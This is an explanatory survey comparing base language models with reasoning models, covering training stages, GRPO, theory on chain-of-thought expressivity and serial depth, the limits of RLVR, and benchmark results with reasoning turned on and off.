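# Base language models and reasoning models compared in capability and internal representation

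## Base models, reasoning models and the questions that separate them

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A reasoning model is a base model trained further to write out intermediate steps, sometimes tens of thousands of words of them, before it gives an answer. Reasoning models usually score much higher on mathematics, programming and science questions, but researchers disagree about what the further training contributes. It may teach ways of solving problems that the base model lacked, or it may make the model reliably solve problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers also disagree about whether a reasoning model's internal states hold more information about the reasoning, or whether the model uses the same states differently.

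Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. In this literature, it means that the model outputs an intermediate trace, whether or not the model reasons as people do.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward network then processes each list separately and adds its result to it. The numbers produced throughout this process are the model's activations, and they change with the input. The weights, the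 billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, change only during training.

At the top of the stack, the network converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. A sampling step then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

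A forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to compute the next token, however hard the question. Writing out intermediate results loosens this limit. If the text so far ends in "5 + 6 =", one pass produces "11", which then enters the first layer of the next pass, where every layer can work on it. Attention also lets later positions read the activations of earlier ones, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so the top layer's output can get back to the first layer only as a written token.

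### The stages of training

The training stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage. The first stage is pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

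Mid-training keeps this objective and changes the data. Olmo 3 was trained at this stage on 100 billion tokens selected to improve code, mathematics and general question answering. A further stage, which extended the length of text it can handle, used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size. The name "Olmo 3 Base" refers to the model after all these stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes it as a stage that narrows the data towards what reinforcement learning will use later.

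Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now on prompts paired with good responses. When the responses are reasoning text from a stronger model, the procedure is called distillation. The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, generated 800,000 samples with its large reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. Some developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

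In all of these stages, the model learns from existing text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually the last stage, trains the model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, an automatic checker compares each final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### How GRPO turns right and wrong answers into a training signal

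The algorithm behind DeepSeek's models, and behind much of the research since, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the rewards in the group are r_1 to r_G, answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference model.

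Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

| Right answers out of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
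| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

In the top and bottom rows, the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero. The group therefore produces no reward signal, so the model learns nothing from a question it fails every time.

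Groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and which therefore carry no gradient, are common. With a success rate p and groups of size G, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no gradient. The share is higher for hard problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a checkpoint with a 2% success rate, at which about 85% of groups of eight carried no gradient. DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question, which by the same formula would still leave 72% of groups without a gradient at that success rate.

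So RLVR cannot directly improve a model on a problem that the starting model never solves. It could still do so indirectly, if training on easier problems raises the success rate on the hard one above zero. The formula does not determine how often that happens.

The checker also doesn't assess the quality of the steps. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it rewarded only a correct final answer and the correct format, with the reasoning inside a pair of tags. The advantage applies to every token of the response, so a bad step in a solution that reaches the correct answer is reinforced as much as a good one.

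### From prompting to reasoning models

Writing out intermediate steps helped language models before anyone trained what is now called a reasoning model. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an early version, in which models wrote intermediate computations on "scratchpads". Chain-of-thought prompting was the method that caught on. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight solved examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models without changing their weights. Small models did not improve, and the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

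That study included two control conditions. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. The model did about as well in both as it did with no steps, which suggests that the gain came neither from the extra tokens alone nor from retrieving relevant knowledge. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that other researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone could get a model to write out the steps.

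On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason in a chain of thought rather than prompted to. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each question. The company hid the raw reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a reasoning model. It trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer during training, though the reward did not explicitly favor length. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began R1's training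 with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

By 2026, the length of a model's reasoning had become an adjustable setting. Anthropic's developer page *Effort* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Some models can skip reasoning altogether, but the trend among top models is away from this option. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to turn thinking off, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" setting for GPT-6 Astra, although several smaller models in the family have one. Turning reasoning off keeps the reasoning model's weights and removes only the written steps, so it creates a third condition that is easy to confuse with both the base model and the reasoning model with reasoning on.

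### Why "base model" is no longer a clean category

A fair comparison needs a base model that has had no training in reasoning, and such models are becoming scarce. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the use of reasoning data in mid-training a trend. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included reasoning traces in mid-training. The mid-training mixture of *EngGPT2* (2026) consists of post-training and reasoning corpora, even though its developers place mid-training before alignment and instruction tuning.

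In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often models write "wait", a familiar sign that a reasoning model is about to reconsider a step. The Qwen2.5 base models almost never write it. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base writes it about five times per thousand tokens, SmolLM3-3B-Base about four times, and all four Qwen3.5 base models roughly one to two times. A single word is a crude measure, since a model can check its work without it, but a base model that writes "wait" as often as a finished reasoning model has clearly been trained on such text.

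The most famous pair has the same problem. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but reported that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models and that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. To rule out this explanation, DeepSeek ran the same kind of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning works without o1-style text in the base model's training data. But Qwen2-Math-7B could still have seen ordinary worked solutions, and the 7.9% is the instruction-tuned version's score, not that of the base model DeepSeek started from.

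Some papers use "base" to mean whatever model they started from. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) calls Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its base model, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses the term for a set of instruction-tuned models. Starting from such models is sensible, because a model too weak to attempt the task would reveal little about what the rewards change. Other studies start from a thinking base, a model that already writes long reasoning, and give it more reinforcement learning.

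A single model family shows how much this matters. Kou and colleagues tested several versions of MiMo-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Starting model | Training added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B base | Reinforcement learning | 65.8% | 76.4% |
| MiMo-7B base | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 65.8% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-7B fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning | 85.6% | 87.6% |

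Reinforcement learning adds 10.6 points in the first row but only 2.0 in the last, partly because a model already at 85.6% has less room to improve. Still, a reader who saw only the last row would conclude that reinforcement learning does almost nothing. Comparing only the base and final models would lead the reader to credit it with 21.8 points, most of which came from imitation.

To interpret a result, readers need to know which two models the researchers compared and whether the second came from RLVR or distillation. RLVR selects among the model's own attempts, while distillation supplies text from a stronger model that the student might never have produced. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. Kou and colleagues studied 18 models trained with reinforcement learning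 directly from base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still hardly ever wrote the word. Of 14 models that learned from reasoning traces on a similar base, 13 did write it. A finding about a distilled model's self-corrections may therefore reflect its teacher's text and provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

Researchers often cannot compare a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) notes that many recent releases include the model after RLVR but not the base checkpoint. Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size in 2025, has no released base, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from open models, which are usually much smaller than the commercial ones.

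### What the evidence has to settle

Researchers comparing a reasoning model with its base model ask whether it solves problems that the base model cannot solve at all, whether it solves the same problems more reliably, and whether its activations carry more information about the reasoning. Testing each problem once cannot distinguish the first two possibilities. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, the reasoning model could be able to solve twice as many problems, or it could be solving the same problems on more of its attempts. To tell which, researchers sample many answers to each problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. To answer the third question, they need access to the network's activations, and they often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from them.

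In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined all three questions in one small model, OLMo-2-1B, at 13 checkpoints of its RLVR training. On GSM8K, its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Probes for detecting reasoning mistakes that the researchers had planted in the problems scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with no change larger than the measurement uncertainty. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to give its best reasoning first, without changing the reasoning itself. However, training raised first-try accuracy by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find, and a probe for planted mistakes would not detect whether the model's representations of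 other information had become richer.

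## What theory says about written steps and about reinforcement learning

A reasoning model normally has the same architecture as its base model but different weights. Mathematical results about what a transformer can compute therefore apply to both. The best established result is that a transformer can solve harder problems if it writes intermediate steps than if it has to answer immediately. A newer and weaker argument is that RLVR may be unable to teach solutions that the starting model practically never produces.

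### What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the work grows as the input gets longer. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer, doing one operation at a time, can solve in a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. The class TC0 contains the problems that a shallow parallel circuit can solve, meaning one that may have many gates but whose longest chain of gates from input to output does not grow with the input. Adding up a list of numbers modulo 7 is in TC0. Solving a system of linear equations is in P and, by a widely held conjecture, outside TC0.

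A forward pass resembles a shallow circuit because it handles all token positions in parallel and has a fixed number of layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps inside the circuit class TC0. Each written token adds another forward pass, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much these extra passes help for an input of length n.

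| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with a very small working memory |
| About n | Any task that needs only a single reading of the input and a fixed number of possible states to keep track of |
| About n² | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

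For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Their proof for larger numbers of steps has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, writing one token per machine step. Each token records a change to the machine's memory, and attention looks up the latest change at the location the machine needs. The construction requires small modifications to the standard transformer, but the upper limits hold without them.

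Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic expressions and linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, so each number fits in one token. Without writing out steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve these problems at every length unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length. If it writes out ordinary working, a transformer of fixed size can solve them, with five layers enough for arithmetic and four for equations.

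Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on these problems and on two standard programming exercises. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were nearly perfect, even on equations with five variables, whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even though some had five layers.

The impossibility results depend on the conjecture that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, a class of slightly deeper circuits. Theorists widely believe this but have not proved it.

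### An example: shuffling five objects

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that makes the difference easy to see. Five objects stand in a row, and the model reads a list of shuffles. Each shuffle lists the objects' old positions in their new order, so "2 3 1 5 4" puts the second object first, the third second, and so on.

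| Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
| 1 3 2 4 5 | D C B A E |

A model that writes down the row after each shuffle needs only the last row and the next shuffle to work out each new row. The thousandth step is no harder than the first, apart from finding the right place in the list.

A model that answers at once has to do all its computation within its layers. If it applied one shuffle per layer, it would run out of layers after a few dozen shuffles. It could instead merge neighbouring shuffles in parallel, which turns 1,000 shuffles into 500, then 250, and leaves one after about 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed. Under the same conjecture, no method with a fixed number of layers works for lists of every length. The result holds only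 for five or more objects, because shuffles of four or fewer have shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers.

The theorem is about lists of unlimited length. If each round of merging took one layer, 40 layers would be enough for about a trillion shuffles. So a large model that fails on a list of 50 has failed to learn the merging method rather than reached the theoretical limit. In Li and colleagues' experiments, small transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five objects.

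Worked steps also give a model more information during training, so the improvement might not come from extra computation. To test this, Li and colleagues trained some models to predict the same intermediate rows without writing them down and reading them back. Those models still could not solve the task well, so the benefit depended on feeding the intermediate results back into the model.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth, given T written steps, can compute whatever any logic circuit of T gates can. It does this by writing the output of one gate per token.

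### Extra tokens that carry no content

Writing out steps gives a model more positions at which to compute, as well as intermediate results to read back. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated these effects by replacing the steps with rows of dots. One of their tasks was to decide whether a list of digit strings contains three that add up to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

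A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on this task with dots. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps. The dots help because the network can add up a different pair of strings at each dot's position in parallel, and the next layer can then look for a matching third. But every dot is the same token, so it carries no result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Pfau and colleagues show that a model with dots stays inside TC0 if the number of dots is at most a fixed power of the input length. The dots allow more parallel computation but don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps, so they would not solve the shuffling problem for lists of every length.

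It was also hard to train the models to use the dots. They learned only when their training included worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. They did not learn from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to use dots in 2022.

More recent models do gain some accuracy from filler tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a two-fact addition task from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, when the task was already in the model's context. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also benefited from filler when its written reasoning was suppressed.

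### How much sequential computation fits between two tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified the limit on unwritten computation. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can require between one readable token and the next. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and adding n numbers counts as about log₂ n, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

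The exact value would require finding the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same job as the network, which is usually infeasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead counted the operations along the longest path through the network as built, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a text of T tokens, the bound is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. For the much smaller Gemma 3 1B the maximum is 4,490. These are counts of arithmetic operations, and a single step of reasoning may use many of them, so a bound of 11,662 does not mean that the model can reason through thousands of steps unseen.

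Written tokens remove this limit because each one can start a new chain. Designs that feed activations back into the network also remove it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that transformers looped this way can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations.

The measure also depends on a judgement about which parts of the computation people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model. For a model that revises a block of text over several rounds, the bound is 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between the rounds and 608,016 if they cannot.

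When comparing base and reasoning models, the important choice is how to treat the chain of thought after reinforcement learning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the measure that researchers can settle before training begins and that allows for prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning. Under this version, a base model and a reasoning model with the same architecture and use get the same score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think chains of thought are probably still readable, because pretraining has shaped them more than reasoning training has, but that much more reasoning training could change this.

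### When written steps lower accuracy

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested when written steps help in practice. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to judge whether each statement was true. Some models wrote a proof before the verdict, and others gave the verdict immediately. The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

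On the broadest set of statements, which were varied and had fairly short proofs, models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered directly, especially when the models were larger. The result reversed on statements built from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), which vary little but can have extremely long proofs. On these statements, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered directly beat its proof-writing counterpart by as much as 50 percentage points.

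The theorems describe networks that carry out every step correctly, so they don't rule out this result, even though they suggest that sequential computation should matter most on long problems. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The proof-writing models generally made fewer wrong true-or-false judgements, but on the deep problems they often never reached a verdict. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), an account for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Tong and Çakar suggest that long traces dilute the information needed for the right answer. Their theory comes from a simpler task, and they do not claim that it explains every failure of the large models.

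The experiment used proofs from a fixed search procedure and no reinforcement learning, so the models had no chance to learn from their own failed attempts or to find shorter proofs, as they might have with RLVR. The experiment is good evidence that longer written reasoning can hurt performance, but weaker evidence about where today's reasoning models would fail.

### Can RLVR reach solutions that the model never samples?

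RLVR learns nothing from a question the model always fails. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *The Invisible Leash* to prove that RLVR cannot raise the probability of a correct response if the starting model gives it a probability of exactly zero. So if both models get unlimited attempts, the trained model is no more likely to solve a problem than the starting model.

The argument is easiest to follow if training is treated as pure reweighting. Let q(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y, and let R(y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Among all the ways to reach a given higher success rate, the one that changes the starting model least is

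π(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(β · R(y))

where a larger β means a stronger push towards correct answers. This multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Suppose the model gives one correct solution 6% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With β at its limit, the two solutions rise to 75% and 25%. The model is now always right, but it has no new solution, and it still prefers the same one by three to one.

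The theorem assumes that the model gives some texts a probability of exactly zero and that it trains only on its own samples. Real language models don't meet the first assumption, because they compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every possible text, a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. Taken literally, then, the theorem rules out nothing for a real model. Distillation also violates the second assumption, because it trains the model on another model's samples.

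They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, below which a response would rarely come up in training. This doesn't work well for single responses. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, that exact text had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, even though the text is ordinary. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct responses to a question makes more sense, and a later version of the paper counts by question.

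A further theorem limits how likely a rare response can become if training keeps the model close to its starting point, but the bound is loose. It allows a response's probability to rise from below 0.01% to about 14% even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model is only 0.01 and the other terms take their most restrictive values. At a divergence of 0.5, the bound reaches 100%.

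In theory, RLVR can make a rare solution common. In the reweighting formula, a success rate of 0.01% becomes 50% if β is large enough, and the later version of the paper points out that reweighting can bring rare solutions within practical reach. But training has to find those solutions first, and at a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains a correct answer. Researchers also have trouble telling whether a model solves a problem rarely or never. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at the 95% confidence level.

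The strongest practical reply to Wu and colleagues is that a new solution can consist of familiar steps. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the success rate on the hard problem becomes 35%, even if the model never solved that problem during training. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest something similar for a few puzzles on which RLVR did extend what the model could solve, namely that the base model could perform parts of the task but seldom put them together correctly.

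The reweighting formula treats each question separately, so it leaves out transfer between questions. In a neural network, all questions share the same weights, so an update on one question changes the answer probabilities on others, which can improve or worsen performance on them. How far skills carry over from easy problems to hard ones depends on the model and the training data, and measuring this requires training runs that control what the starting model knows.

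### Why the theorems do not separate the two kinds of model

The theoretical results on written steps compare a transformer that writes intermediate steps before answering with one that answers directly. Chain-of-thought prompting showed that base models can write steps too, so a base model and a reasoning model with the same architecture and the same number of tokens face the same theoretical limits.

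Part of the difference in capability may come from the number of tokens each model writes. If a base model stops after 200 tokens and a reasoning model continues for 20,000, the reasoning model runs up to 100 times as many sequential forward passes. In theory, this could help on some problems, provided the extra tokens contribute to the solution. But a base model could, in principle, also write 20,000 useful tokens, and the theorems do not predict whether it will.

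Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their positive results do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively, and they suggest investigating reinforcement learning. Their theorems also concern only which answers a network can produce from which inputs. Two networks could give the same answers with quite different activations, so we cannot infer from the theorems whether a reasoning model represents its reasoning more richly than a base model does.

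## How far apart the two kinds of model score

The best-known measurement of the gap is DeepSeek's comparison of R1-Zero with its own base model. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.6% for the base model. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain depended on allowing longer responses. Because these scores are averages, they don't show whether the model solved new problems or solved the same ones more often.

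### One model with its thinking off and on

Researchers can compare scores without changing the weights by turning a model's written reasoning off and on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results for one model, V4-Pro, with reasoning off and with reasoning on at two levels of effort.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
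| Apex | Very hard competition mathematics | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| SWE Verified | Fixing bugs in real software, as an agent | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MCPAtlas | Using software tools, as an agent | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
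| SimpleQA-Verified | Recall of single facts | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Thinking triples the score on HMMT but adds only about five points on the two agent benchmarks. One likely reason is that an agent works in many rounds even with thinking off. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 rounds on the coding tasks, and after each one the model could read the result of its last command. This gives the model long sequential computation and feedback without a separate block of reasoning.

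The mathematics gap is hard to attribute to thinking alone, because DeepSeek also varied the context window, from 8,000 tokens with thinking off to 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max. The mathematics prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning even with thinking off, so the 31.7% is not a score for immediate answers. With thinking off, the smaller V4-Flash beat V4-Pro on HMMT by 40.8% to 31.7%, although V4-Pro was slightly ahead at both other settings. A thinking-off score may depend heavily on how much working a model includes in its answer.

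Most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for OpenAI's model on an index of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million |

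Going from low to medium effort adds nine points for 7.9 million tokens, while going from high to max adds two points for 28.7 million. On a coding benchmark run by the testing firm Vals.ai, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low, 89.8% at high and 88.4% at max, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The 1.4-point drop from high to max could easily be noise. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by contrast, reports that accuracy rose steadily with effort on both reasoning and agent benchmarks.

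### Where thinking adds little

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had found that writing out steps helps models mainly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the two methods were almost equally accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

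It is no longer safe to generalize that thinking does not help with knowledge. That still roughly describes V4-Pro at High, where fact recall improves by only 1.2 points, but at Max recall improves by 12.9 points. Perhaps very long reasoning lets the model bring up related facts and check candidate answers against them.

On easy questions, thinking mostly makes models more consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses tasks that people find simple. At both low and high effort, models succeeded at least once in four attempts on nearly every family of tasks. Higher effort did much more to raise the share of families on which all four attempts succeeded, from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's gain was 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but 3.1 points on vision tasks, presumably because writing more text does little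 for a model that has misread the image.

Difficulty also matters within a single type of task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 160 questions about the best explanation for a set of facts. High reasoning effort raised its overall accuracy only from 82.5% to 86.3%. On the third of the questions that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, while on the easiest third it did not rise significantly. A benchmark of mostly easy questions can therefore hide a difference that appears on harder ones.

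*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found something similar in sentiment classification. The reasoning version did worse than the ordinary one in 14% of comparisons on fine-grained emotion recognition, but in 36% to 57% on simpler tasks. If reasoning made no difference, the reasoning version would do worse about half the time, so reasoning is better described as useless than harmful on the simpler tasks.

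### Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses questions designed to show this effect. In one set, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. In its reasoning traces, the model repeatedly returned to the irrelevant numbers.

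Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled condition, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural condition, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between the shortest and longest responses, but only in the natural condition. That drop does not show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because it appeared in both conditions.

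The harm from longer reasoning also varied by model and task. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate as its requested reasoning budget grew. On standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K, none of the models got worse with longer reasoning. The study shows that long reasoning can fail in particular ways, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

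Asking for more deliberation can also make models worse at recognizing questions that have no determinate answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognized such questions 77.1% of the time when told to answer directly and 62.1% of the time under the instruction that asked for the most deliberation. Accuracy on control questions that did have an answer stayed near 82% under all the instructions. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that on character-level tasks such as detecting palindromes, thinking hurt Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

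On ordinary benchmarks, accuracy usually rises over a wide range of token budgets, then falls slightly as the budget grows further. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy was 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the model got about five fewer right at 16,000 tokens than at the peak.

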